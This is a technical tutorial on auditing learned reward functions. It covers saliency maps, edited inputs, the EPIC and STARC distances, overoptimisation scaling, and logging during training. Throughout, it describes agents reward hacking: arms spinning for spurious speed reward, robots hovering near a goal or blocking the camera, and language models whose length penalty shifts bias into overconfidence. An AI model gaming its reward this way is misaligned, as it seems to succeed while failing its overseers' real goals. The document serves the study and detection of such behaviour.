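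The reaching arm folded up and spun very fast. The network's inputs included the speed of each joint, which does not affect the true reward, but fast-moving states had slightly higher rewards in the data, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. If this weight adds 0.1 per unit of speed, a recorded attempt at speed 2 gains only 0.2, which rarely changes its rank, but an arm spinning at speed 200 gains 20. On the test data, the network correctly scored a folded arm below a successful reach, but it scored a folded, spinning arm higher than either.

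In the scratching task, the network had all the measurements it needed but didn't combine them into the right rule. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the target, has moved far enough since the last contact, and doesn't press too hard. When the researchers added an input indicating whether a scratch had just happened, performance rose sharply. They suspect that networks learn simple correlations that hold throughout an attempt more easily than rules that apply only at certain moments.

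Some remedies helped in one task but not in another. Removing irrelevant inputs greatly improved the reaching arm but not the feeding robot, because the feeding reward depends on the spoon's position relative to the mouth. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the feeding robot's success rate from 6% to 60%, but the scratching robot's rate never rose above about 1%. The problem did not occur in a simulated running task where the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. There, the reward fitted to the largest data set correctly scored the good policy above the bad one.

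A reward may also need information that the agent can do without. In a separate feeding experiment, Tien and colleagues hid the food from the reward network. A robot trained on the learned reward brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. It succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the network had all the relevant inputs. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food. A developer can therefore check whether the reward's inputs include everything the goal depends on before fitting the reward.

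These data were comparisons of noisy expert attempts, so they are only indirect evidence about rewards learned from demonstrations. They were also less varied than the 52,326 pairs suggest, because all the pairs came from 324 attempts. If each of the six noise levels supplied 54 attempts, about 84% of the pairs compared attempts with different amounts of noise, and many of those would have been easy to rank. Still, the data included failures such as spilled food and flailing arms. Successful demonstrations correspond to the expert with no random actions, so they cover failures less than these data do.

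### Held-out accuracy

Low accuracy on held-out data is a good reason to stop, because a reward that is inaccurate on familiar behaviour is unlikely to do better on unfamiliar behaviour. High accuracy shows only that the reward fits the kind of behaviour in the test set, and small differences between high accuracies mean little. When Tien and colleagues simulated judges who made errors, some rewards with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse behaviour than rewards trained on less data that had 98.5% accuracy.

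A single accuracy figure also combines two errors with different consequences. In *VLAW* (2026), a vision-language model watches videos of robot attempts and judges whether they succeeded. Its yes-or-no answers matched the researchers' hand labels on 25 of 40 attempts. It rejected 7 of the 22 successes and accepted 8 of the 18 failures. Rejecting successes slows learning, but rewarding failures can teach an agent to repeat them. The researchers greatly reduced the false positives by accepting an attempt only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8.

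Held-out data are a stricter test if they come from different conditions from the training data. In the pot task, frames from the same recording share lighting, camera angle and the operator's sleeve, so a network that relies on the sleeve will also do well on randomly held-out frames. A developer could instead hold out every recording from one operator or one afternoon.

Each fitted reward also needs its own check, even if the data and method stay the same. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built small grid tasks with deliberately added spurious features. In one, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while the agent moves and calms when the agent stops. In attempts that go straight to the goal and stop there, calm water predicts success, but an agent could calm the water by stopping anywhere. With standard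 preference learning, the average true return over five runs was 12.9, with a standard deviation of 8.2. Chen and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how often a run learned the spurious goal.

### Sensitivity maps

A sensitivity map, also called a saliency map, shows which parts of the input affect the learned reward. The simplest kind uses the gradient ∂r̂/∂xᵢ, which measures how fast the reward changes with a slight change in the input xᵢ, such as a pixel or a joint angle. An occlusion map shows how much the reward changes when each patch of an image is blurred, one at a time.

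Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, applied both kinds to rewards fitted under very favourable conditions. Each step of expert play in the data was labelled with its true reward, so no error could come from a wrong model of the demonstrator. In the video game Seaquest, the occlusion map most consistently highlighted the score display. The display changes at the same step as the reward, so the network could predict the reward from a change in the digits. In Breakout, where the display changes one step later, the map highlighted the ball instead.

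A developer who finds the score display highlighted knows what to test next. But a gradient describes only small changes to one input, so it can be wrong elsewhere even if it looks right on the recordings. Tien and colleagues found that the learned reward's gradient for the spoon's position stayed nearly constant along the robot's path, whereas the correct gradient would change sign at the mouth. They mapped the gradient along a path the trained robot took. Before training the robot, a developer would have had mostly paths in front of the mouth, where a constant gradient is correct.

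A small gradient can still add a lot of reward if its input can become very large, as happened with the spinning arm. A developer should therefore compare each gradient with the range of values an agent could reach on that input, which may be much wider than the range in the recordings.

### Hand-made inputs

If a sensitivity map suggests that a learned reward responds to a feature other than the goal, a developer can test this by constructing an input in which the feature and the goal no longer occur together. Michaud and colleagues did this for a reward fitted in a small grid world, where an agent gets a true reward of 1 for covering a goal block and 0 otherwise. The network received one image from before each move and one from after it. The first image shows where the goal is, but the map showed that the output depended almost entirely on the second.

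The researchers guessed that the network gave 1 when no goal block was visible and 0 otherwise. This works in ordinary play because the agent hides the block by standing on it. They then edited the images:

- With the goal block removed altogether, the output was close to 1, although the agent had reached nothing.
- With two goal blocks, one of them just reached, the output was close to 0.
- With many goal blocks, the output was a large negative number.

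In effect, the reward was higher when no goal block was visible. For the pot task, a developer could take one picture of the gripper in its usual final position above an open pot and another of a covered pot with the gripper well away from it. If the first picture scores higher, the reward depends too much on the gripper.

In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) made the same kind of change to a whole test set. A simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, and within each task the larger cube was always the same colour during training. The researchers fitted a separate reward to images from each task and then swapped the colours. The table gives the share of pairs in which the reward scored the correct attempt higher.

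| Task | Same colours as in training | Colours swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Pick | 83% | 17% |
| Push | 100% | 61% |
| Place | 98% | 46% |
| Pull | 100% | 5% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the 5% for pulling means the reward depended almost entirely on colour. The ordinary test set could not reveal this because it had the same link between colour and size. When the networks received numerical measurements instead of images, accuracy fell less after the swap, to between 54% and 99%.

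A wrong output on an edited image does not always lead to bad behaviour. Michaud and colleagues trained an agent on the learned grid-world reward in a new environment with two goal blocks. The reward's outputs were badly wrong there, about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly below 0 otherwise, yet the agent did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. This is probably because covering one of the two blocks still reduced the number of visible blocks, so reaching a goal scored higher than not reaching one.

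Results in Seaquest were more mixed. With the score display present, an agent trained on the learned reward scored 712, compared with 1,746 for an agent trained on the true reward. Without the display, the learned reward became very noisy, but an agent trained on it still scored 540, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward. The learned reward was a poor substitute in both cases, but it still had some use without the score display, its main cue.

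A developer who finds, by editing inputs, that a reward depends on the wrong thing still has to check whether an agent could exploit the error. Michaud and colleagues point out that an agent in the grid world could do so if the environment contained an object that removed all the goal blocks. The agent would get the learned reward by going to that object, but its true return would be 0. They also warn that these methods can create a false sense of security because they may miss some problems.

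### Ranking known good and bad behaviour

An agent maximises the return over a whole attempt, which a test of single images does not measure. A developer can therefore collect attempts of known quality, have a person rank them, and compare that ranking with the order of their learned returns. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn this comparison into a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. If there are no ties, it is

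(P − Q) / (P + Q)

where P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. It ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones, and it does not require a true reward.

In their driving example, a safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked has 0 and a crash has −50. These values order the three outcomes sensibly, but the reward must also rank gambles, since no driver is perfectly safe. A policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than the 0 for parking. This reward favours driving over parking whenever the chance of a crash is below one in six. If a person ranks parking above the 10% risk of a crash but agrees with the reward on the other five pairs of these four options, the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

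The attempts should start from the same state or the same mix of states. Otherwise, potential shaping can change how they rank by return, because it shifts each return by an amount that depends on the starting state. In one study, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners chose rewards that trained good policies 41% more often when they had access to the coefficient.

A developer can test whether a learned reward ranks success above failure with just two videos, one of a successful attempt at a task and one of a failed attempt. Even large models built for robotics can fail this test. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model designed partly to estimate a robot's progress, gave 5 out of 5 to a failed attempt to open a drawer and 2 out of 5 to a successful one.

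Even a perfect coefficient covers only the failures included in the test. The feeding reward ranked 98% of the test pairs correctly. It would probably have failed on an attempt that ended behind the person's head, but the test could have shown this only if someone had thought to include such an attempt. For the pot, the list should include deliberate failures that look like success or produce similar measurements, such as dropping the lid and carrying on, hovering just above the rim, or blocking the camera with the arm. It should also include extreme movements that no operator would make.

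### Distances from the true reward

In a simulator or benchmark where the true reward is known, a developer can compare it with the learned reward directly. Simply subtracting one from the other would count rescaling and potential shaping as differences. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which ignores both. It first replaces each reward R with a standard version:

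C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

Here S, S′ and A are states and an action drawn at random. Shaping cancels out: raising the potential Φ(s), for example, lowers R(s, a, s′) and raises −R(s, A, S′) by the same amount. The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two standard versions over a chosen collection of steps, and the distance is

√((1 − ρ)/2)

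The EPIC distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much true return is lost by following the learned reward's best policy, provided the steps used to compute the distance cover what the best policies under both rewards would do.

Mirage, a reward designed for a maze with a wall, shows why coverage matters. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives more reward than the goal does. The table gives EPIC distances from the true reward on three collections of steps for Mirage, for rewards AIRL learned from demonstrations, and for one reward learned from comparisons. The last column gives the average true return of agents trained from scratch on each reward. Agents trained on the true reward averaged −5.2.

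| Reward | Random steps | Expert steps | Mixture | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |

Mirage looks almost perfect on expert steps because the expert never goes near the mirage. Random movement rarely reaches it either. Mixing expert and random actions works better because the expert actions take the agent around the wall and the random ones take it off the direct path. A developer who measured the distance only on successful demonstrations would have accepted Mirage, even though the agents trained on it were the second worst in the table.

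Tien and colleagues found the same weakness in rewards that were not designed to fool the test. On the data used for fitting, a larger network was slightly closer to the true reward than a smaller one (a distance of 0.21 against 0.23). On the states that agents visited during training, it was further away (0.71 against 0.60). A distance of 0.71 means that the larger network's output on those states was essentially uncorrelated with the true reward.

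Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, identified a further problem with EPIC. It removes shaping but not redistribution between an action's possible outcomes. Two rewards can share a large redistribution term that makes them highly correlated, yet differ in the small part that determines behaviour. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that removes both. One version replaces R with

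E[ R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) ]

where S′ is now drawn from the states that can follow s and a, and V(s) is the expected return from s under some fixed policy, such as acting at random. It then scales the result to a standard size and measures the distance between the two rewards.

Switching to a policy that the learned reward scores as no worse can still lower the true return. Skalse and colleagues prove that the largest such loss, as a share of the gap in true return between the best and worst policies, lies between two positive constant multiples of the STARC distance between the learned and true rewards. The worst-case loss is therefore small if and only if the distance is small. The proof assumes a finite environment. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the actual loss had a correlation of 0.856 with a STARC distance and 0.778 with EPIC.

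Distances estimated from samples are less exact. In a simulated reaching task with continuous movements, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped version of it, although the correct distance is 0. The estimates were 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the opposite of the true reward, so they ranked the three rewards correctly despite being inaccurate.

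Both distances are mainly useful for testing a learning method in simulation before applying it to a task without a known reward. When the reward is unknown, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods and treating a large group of similar ones as more likely to be correct. Agreement is weak evidence if all the methods used the same 20 recordings, because they may all have learned the same spurious feature.

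### Later audits of language-model rewards

Recent audits have extended these checks to reward models that score language models' answers. Developers usually train such reward models on people's comparisons of answers. *RewardExplainer* (2026) partly automates the search for edited inputs and identifies six surface cues or habits that may earn undeserved reward. The researchers then had a language model add such a cue to rejected answers without changing their substance. Further training on pairs that included these rewritten answers improved three reward models' results on two benchmarks for this kind of bias.

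A bias can remain even when a reward model's benchmark score improves. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) studies corrections that target one feature, such as answer length. A typical correction estimates how strongly the reward depends on length in a fixed set of test answers and subtracts the part due to length. The correction succeeds on those answers by construction. But a language model trained on the corrected reward produces different answers, in which length, confidence and flattery may be related differently.

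Lamparth and colleagues prove that, because of this gap, identical test scores can accompany very different outcomes. They construct four cases with the same reward, correction and test data, which differ only in the language model that the developer starts from. In the first case, training on the corrected reward gives better answers than training on the original one. In the second, the answers also improve, but another bias changes too. In the third, the bias moves to another feature and the answers don't improve, and in the fourth, the correction makes them worse without moving the bias. Every score computed from the test data, including accuracy and EPIC or STARC distances, is identical in all four cases, even if it uses the true reward of each test answer. STARC's guarantee still holds for a distance computed over a whole finite environment, but a fixed sample of answers covers much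 less than that.

The researchers also produced such a shift in practice by training a small language model with a penalty on length. As they increased the penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice questions would have called the correction a success. Without the penalty, the same training left confidence and open-ended accuracy at their starting levels.

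Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections, and none came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere. They recommend measuring several features at once, on answers that the reward has selected or answers from a model trained on that reward. Selecting answers takes less compute because it needs no training. In this method, called *best-of-N*, the developer samples N answers to each question from an existing model and examines the one with the highest reward.

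They applied this test to an earlier correction for length. Across a whole set of test answers, the correction had reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N compares answers to the same question, and in those comparisons four of the five reward models now favoured shorter answers. For three of them, this new bias was stronger than the original one.

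A robot developer can do much the same by letting a cloned policy attempt the task 50 times and watching the few attempts with the highest learned reward. If the pot is open in any of them, the reward needs work. However, the test covers only what the cloned policy does, and a policy that copies successful feeding will rarely move the spoon behind the person's head. A reward that passes may still be a bad target for training, as the dense R-AIRL reward was.

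## Training an agent on the learned reward

All the checks described so far use existing behaviour. During training, the agent produces new behaviour and keeps whatever raises the learned reward, so an error in the learned reward that no test case covered can become the agent's main source of reward.

### Why training finds the errors

A learned reward is the true reward plus an error, r̂ = R + ε. Returns add up in the same way, so the expected learned return of a policy π is

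J_r̂(π) = J_R(π) + J_ε(π)

Training raises the sum of the true return and the error in the learned return, whichever part the increase comes from. It therefore favors a worse policy if that policy gains more from the error than it loses in true return.

Suppose a success detector for the pot task gives a reward of 1 at the end of an episode if it fires and 0 otherwise. It fires on every real success and on 5% of ordinary failures, such as a lid left on the table. A policy that covers the pot 60% of the time and otherwise fails in ordinary ways earns an average of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.62 per episode. Now suppose the detector also fires whenever the arm holds the lid at a certain angle just above the rim, a pose that appears nowhere in the data. A policy that always moves to this pose earns 1.0 per episode without ever covering the pot, while one that covers the pot 95% of the time earns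 about 0.95.

The detector correctly classifies about 98% of the honest policy's episodes but misclassifies every episode from the hovering policy. *RoboReward* shows a real example of this kind of mistake, in which Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave a perfect score to an attempt that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel, not clearly placed on it.

Whether an agent finds the hover pose depends partly on its initial policy. An agent that starts with random movements almost never covers the pot, so most of its episodes earn about 0.05. Hovering near the rim is easier than seating the lid, and the first time the agent does it by chance, it earns 20 times the usual reward. An agent that starts from a cloned policy with a 60% success rate may never try the pose, and the same detector could then train it to cover the pot reliably.

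Choosing the policy with the highest learned return favours policies whose returns are overestimated, even when the learned reward has no single large loophole. Suppose 100 policies are equally good, and their learned returns contain random, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The policy with the highest learned return will be overrated by about 2.5 on average. With 10,000 policies, it will be overrated by about 3.9. If the policies' true returns instead vary as much as the errors do, and independently of them, about half of the top policy's lead over the average policy is real, so choosing it still helps.

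Training an agent on a learned reward does harm when the reward's largest errors are on bad behaviour. This is likely if the reward was fitted to successful demonstrations, because its largest errors tend to be on behaviour the demonstrations don't include. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a learned reward as a weighted mixture of true acceptability and a spurious feature. It gives a small example in which training lowers the share of acceptable outputs, even though the reward predicted acceptability in the training data.

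### How far training can push a learned reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this effect in language models. The researchers used one reward model in place of human judgement, trained a second on its labels, and then optimised against the second, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-N selection. With both methods, the score from the first model eventually fell as optimisation continued, an effect they called *overoptimisation*.

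One measure of optimisation is K, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained policy and the one it started from. For best-of-N, which chooses the best of N answers, the usual figure is log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 1.8 for N = 16 and 8 for N = 8,192. As K grows, the true score at first rises roughly in proportion to √K, then levels off or falls.

The point at which it stops rising depends on how much data the developer used to fit the reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the gain in true reward is at most

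σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across possible answers, M is the number of comparisons in the data, and p is the chance that an answer is relevant to a given question. The two terms are two separate limits. A policy that has hardly moved from its starting point can't have gained much. And M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the data cannot support a larger gain than picking the best relevant one among them. Beyond K ≈ log(pM), further optimisation has no more information to use and risks exploiting errors.

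The model assumes that the quality of one answer gives no information about another's, which is too pessimistic for a neural network that generalises. The experiments are therefore more persuasive than the proof. Aouad and colleagues fitted small reward models to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a much larger model, and recorded the best true score that each could produce. Both √(log M) and log M fitted the results almost perfectly for the smallest reward model, but √(log M) fitted significantly better for two larger ones. Both formulas imply that extra data allows little additional optimisation. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, for example, raises √(log M) by only 40%. The results come from comparisons of text, so they don't show how much a robot developer could optimise a reward learned from 20 demonstrations, though it is unlikely to be much.

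### Frozen rewards in Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine video games without giving them the score. Each agent first imitated a few episodes by an expert player. An annotator then compared pairs of 1.7-second clips of the agent's play, and a network learned to give the preferred clips a higher reward. The agent trained on this reward, the annotator compared clips of its new behaviour, and the cycle repeated, with up to 6,800 comparisons in total. Some runs also included comparisons that automatically ranked a clip from the demonstrations above a clip of the agent's early play.

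In most runs, the annotator was a program that preferred the clip with more points, so human mistakes could not explain the reward's errors. The researchers also blacked out the score display so that the network could not infer the reward from the displayed score, as the network in Michaud and colleagues' Seaquest experiment did. The method beat plain imitation in seven of the nine games.

Ibarz and colleagues then froze the learned reward from the best run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In no game did the new agents do significantly better than those trained while the reward was still changing, although a fixed reward should make the task easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse, and their game scores collapsed during training while the predicted reward climbed.

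They suggest that imprecise timing made some of these rewards exploitable. Comparing two clips shows which one contains more reward, but not when the reward occurs. A network that rewards approaching a key instead of picking it up will still rank most clips correctly, because in ordinary play an approach usually ends with picking up the key. An agent trained on that reward could then collect it repeatedly by approaching the key and retreating.

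Ibarz and colleagues found no lasting exploitation when the learned reward was updated throughout the agent's training. If an agent begins to approach and retreat, clips of this soon reach the annotator, who rates them poorly, and the agent stops receiving reward for it after the next update. Sometimes the score still dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained mistakes. A temporary drop is harmless in a video game, but a robot might break several pots before the next batch of labels arrives.

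Updating the learned reward also corrects only the errors that the annotator recognises. In Pong and Breakout, human annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so the agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. More labels from the same people would have reinforced this.

The comparison is limited evidence about demonstrations, since the rewards also relied on thousands of comparisons, and the published curves of rising reward and falling score show only one run per game. Freezing a learned reward also doesn't always cause a collapse. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports a test of agents trained on a frozen learned reward in several environments. In one run, the policy drove the predicted return far above any achievable true return, while its true performance collapsed.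 Across all runs, however, the effect on average true performance was small and not statistically significant. A developer who trains only once could easily miss such a problem.

### The retraining test

Freezing a learned reward and training a new agent on it is also a way to test the reward. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues argue in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) that researchers should do this routinely. Most earlier work had judged a learned reward by the agent that trained alongside it. That agent may behave well because it received the right correction at each stage, even if the final reward would not teach the task to a new agent. By the end of training, the original agent has stopped making beginners' mistakes, so nothing forces the final reward to score them correctly when a new agent makes them.

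McKinney and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task whose true reward is mostly forward speed. A program compared pairs of short clips using the true reward. The researchers always used 2,000 comparisons but varied the original agent's total training, up to 8 million steps. For each amount of training, they learned ten rewards, froze them, and trained five new agents on each.

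When the original agents trained for longer, they did better, but new agents trained on the learned reward did worse. McKinney and colleagues looked at the clips to find out why. With 1 million training steps, the comparisons covered slow, middling and fast running. With 8 million, the original agent quickly learned to run well, so nearly all the clips showed fast running. The researchers suspect that the resulting reward distinguished good running from very good running but gave poor guidance to an agent that couldn't yet run. Successful demonstrations also lack examples of poor behavior. In a small grid world, however, training the original agent for longer did not noticeably harm the new ones.

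A second grid world has two halves joined by a narrow gap, and the agent earns its true reward by staying in the inner half. The original agent rarely left that half, so the data contained little about the outer one. In the outer half, a single reward network sometimes produced high values for no reason, which McKinney and colleagues call *reward delusions*. If one of these exceeded every reward in the inner half, the best policy under the learned reward was to go to that spot in the outer half. Some new agents trained on the learned reward did much better than the original ones, but almost as many did much worse, with true returns near zero.

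The researchers then replaced the single reward network with the average of five. Every new agent did at least as well as the original agent for its reward, although the original agents' performance hardly changed. Five networks are unlikely to produce a false peak in the same cell, and if their errors are independent, averaging cuts the typical error to about 45% of a single network's. Averaging would help much less with the hover pose if all five networks had learned from the same recordings that a lid near the rim means success.

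To run the test on a learned reward, a developer freezes it, trains several new agents on it from random policies, and measures their success by some means other than the reward. If the new agents fail while the original agent succeeds, the developer can still use the original agent's policy and discard the reward. McKinney and colleagues accept this, but argue that such a method has learned a policy and not a reward. The difference matters when someone fits a new gripper to the robot and wants to retrain. A GAIL discriminator that outputs 0.5 everywhere must fail the test because it gives every state and action the same reward. Other rewards learned from demonstrations can pass, and McKinney and colleagues cite one method in which new agents trained on the learned reward matched the expert.

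Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the new agents may use the same algorithm and explore similarly, so they may all miss the same loophole. The test also requires a lot of extra training, which is practical in a simulator but difficult on a robot arm.

### Robots that learn from predicted reward alone

Every use of a vision-language reward model is a retraining test, because no agent was trained alongside the model. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports a particularly strict version. Robots began with random movements on 40 tasks, across four families of simulated tasks and one real arm. They had no task demonstrations or success signal, and their only reward was a model's estimate of progress.

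The reward model SOLE-R1 takes video as input, describes in words what has changed since the last step, and then gives a progress score. Robots trained on its scores reached a success rate of at least 50% on 24 of the 40 tasks, compared with 7 tasks when GPT-5 was the reward model and 5 when Gemini was. Robots trained with other reward models built for robotics, including Robometer, had almost no success outside one family of simulated tasks.

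Schroeder and colleagues compared the progress that each model predicted for the trained policy with the policy's true success. This separates two kinds of failure. In *reward-hacking* failures, predicted progress is high and true success is low. In *signal-limited* failures, both are low, because the scores were too flat or noisy for the robot to learn from. Failures with GPT-5 and the Gemini models were mostly reward-hacking, while those with SOLE-R1 were mostly signal-limited.

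The researchers also reviewed 100 episodes by hand and classified the main error behind each failure:

| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini-3-Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Misjudged an object that was partly out of view | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Gave credit for looking close to the goal | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
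| Reported success that the images contradicted | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

The fourth row matters most for training. A general model might mistake a gripper next to an object for a grasp, or a blocked view for a lifted object. The robot then learned to put itself or the objects into such positions. SOLE-R1's errors tended to be more conservative. When it gave credit for a gripper near a handle, the score usually stopped at a moderate level. Such a score can still hold a robot back, because the reward at each step is the estimated progress, not the increase in it, so the robot keeps receiving reward while it waits near the handle.

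In the result most relevant to learning from demonstrations, reward hacking increased substantially when Schroeder and colleagues trained a version of SOLE-R1 only on robot videos of near-expert behaviour. Robots learned to hover near objects, line things up, or hide a failure from the camera. The full version had also learned from failures, which the researchers made in simulation by inserting random actions into expert demonstrations. The restricted version had still learned from videos played partly in reverse, which showed progress being undone, but it lacked examples of the many ways an attempt can look nearly right.

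Even at a generous 50% threshold, 16 tasks remained unsolved. The general models in the comparison date from 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about their successors, but newer evidence suggests the underlying difficulty persists. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 reward models and other evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best ones ranked whole attempts well enough for a developer to choose among them. Step-by-step scores were less reliable because they depended more on how far along the attempt was than on the actual state of the task. None of the models indicated when the camera view was insufficient to judge the outcome.

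An agent could exploit both weaknesses, by making the right movements without completing the task or by blocking the camera's view. Liang and colleagues conclude that the harder an agent optimises against a reward, the more faithful the reward needs to be. But their benchmark uses existing videos, so it can't measure how often a trained agent would find these errors.

### When success and failure rise together

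In the Atari games, a falling score revealed the exploitation. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that exploitation can also occur while true success improves. The researchers trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Before training, its policy succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the upper drawer instead 14.1% of the time. The table gives the changes after training, in percentage points.

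| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's own measure of completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The 1.6-point change in the last row is within the margin of error. On a real robot arm, policies trained in simulation with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 8.3% for the starting policy. Success also rose, from 10.8% to 17.5%.

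On the starting policy's episodes, Robometer scored a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, so a developer who tested it on them would have found it fairly accurate. But most of the failures were attempts that achieved little, which are easy to recognise. Against wrong-drawer failures alone, successes scored higher only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing.

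Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula. If training maximises the learned reward minus a penalty λ for moving away from the starting policy π₀, the best policy produces each episode τ with probability proportional to

π₀(τ) exp(r̂(τ)/λ)

When λ is large, a type of episode becomes more common if its average reward is above the average of the episodes it competes with. Robometer gave successes 0.64 on average, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all episodes 0.32, which implies about 0.18 for the remaining failures. Wrong-drawer failures can therefore become more common even though they score lower than successes. In a rough calculation with λ = 0.5 and every episode given the average reward of its type, successes rise from 17% to 30% of episodes and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, while other failures fall from 69% to 47%.

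With stronger optimisation, the highest scores matter more than the averages. In some of Luo and colleagues' runs, wrong-object failures received the highest scores. These failures eventually displaced successes and the success rate fell, which is the more familiar pattern of overoptimisation.

A developer can use the rule to predict problems before training by running the starting policy, labeling the outcomes, and checking whether any type of failure has a higher average reward than the episodes it competes with. Luo and colleagues tried this on a task where the robot had to stack a particular cube. The starting policy chose between two cubes by their position, so stacking the wrong cube competed with stacking the right one. They predicted that wrong stacks would increase in one of three arrangements. After training with Robometer, wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and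 fell to zero in the other two. The rule was right in all nine of their main studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training.

Early episodes cannot be used to predict behaviour that the starting policy never shows. If none of them contains the hover pose, the pose's average reward is unknown, and the agent may still discover the pose during training.

### More capable agents

An agent that learns faster or controls its movements more precisely can reach more of the situations in which its reward is wrong. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, using nine deliberately flawed rewards in four simulated settings: road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the video game Riverraid. They wrote all the rewards by hand, so they knew exactly how each one differed from the true reward, but the experiments are only indirect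 evidence about learned rewards.

In one traffic task, the true goal was to keep journey times short, but the flawed reward measured average speed. A small network let its car merge onto the motorway, which slowed the other cars slightly. A larger network stopped the car on the slip road. Motorway traffic then moved faster and the reward rose, but the stopped car never completed its journey, so the average journey time increased.

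The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of these, the drop was sudden and came when the agent's behaviour changed at a certain network size, a change Pan and colleagues call a *phase transition*. A developer who tested larger and larger networks would have seen steady improvement up to that size. In the traffic setting, letting the agent choose its acceleration more finely also lowered the true reward, while the flawed reward stayed about the same.

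The two rewards did not have to be very different, and in most cases they remained positively correlated, even on the trained agent's behaviour. More capable agents sometimes did better on both. In one version of Riverraid, agents earned the flawed reward by surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks survived longer and so scored more points.

The detector example suggests that learned rewards have the same problem, since a clumsy arm may be unable to hold the hover pose. A reward that trained one agent successfully therefore needs retesting before use with a larger network, a longer run or a more precise robot.

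### What to log during training

A developer cannot detect exploitation from the learned return alone, as Gumbsch and colleagues showed with a nut-and-peg task and Tien and colleagues showed with robots. The developer therefore needs a second measure that the agent does not train on, such as a person's judgment of a sample of episodes.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) shows that the training reward can keep rising after performance on an independent measure starts to fall. The researchers trained a language model on a reward based on marking its answers against a list of criteria, and also tracked an independent score on harder medical questions. Both scores rose at first. The independent score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the training score kept rising to 72%. If the researchers had tracked only the training score, the model would have seemed to improve over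 those last 360 steps.

These records cover the problems described above:

| What to log | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Learned return and independently judged success | The first rises while the second stalls or falls |
| Failures by type, such as dropped lid, hovering or wrong object | One type becomes more common |
| Share of the highest-scoring episodes that failed | It is large at the start, or it grows |
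| Learned return compared with that of the demonstrations | The agent scores far above them |
| Range of each input to the reward, such as joint speed | Values leave the range in the data |
| Difference between the current policy and a trusted one | A sudden jump |

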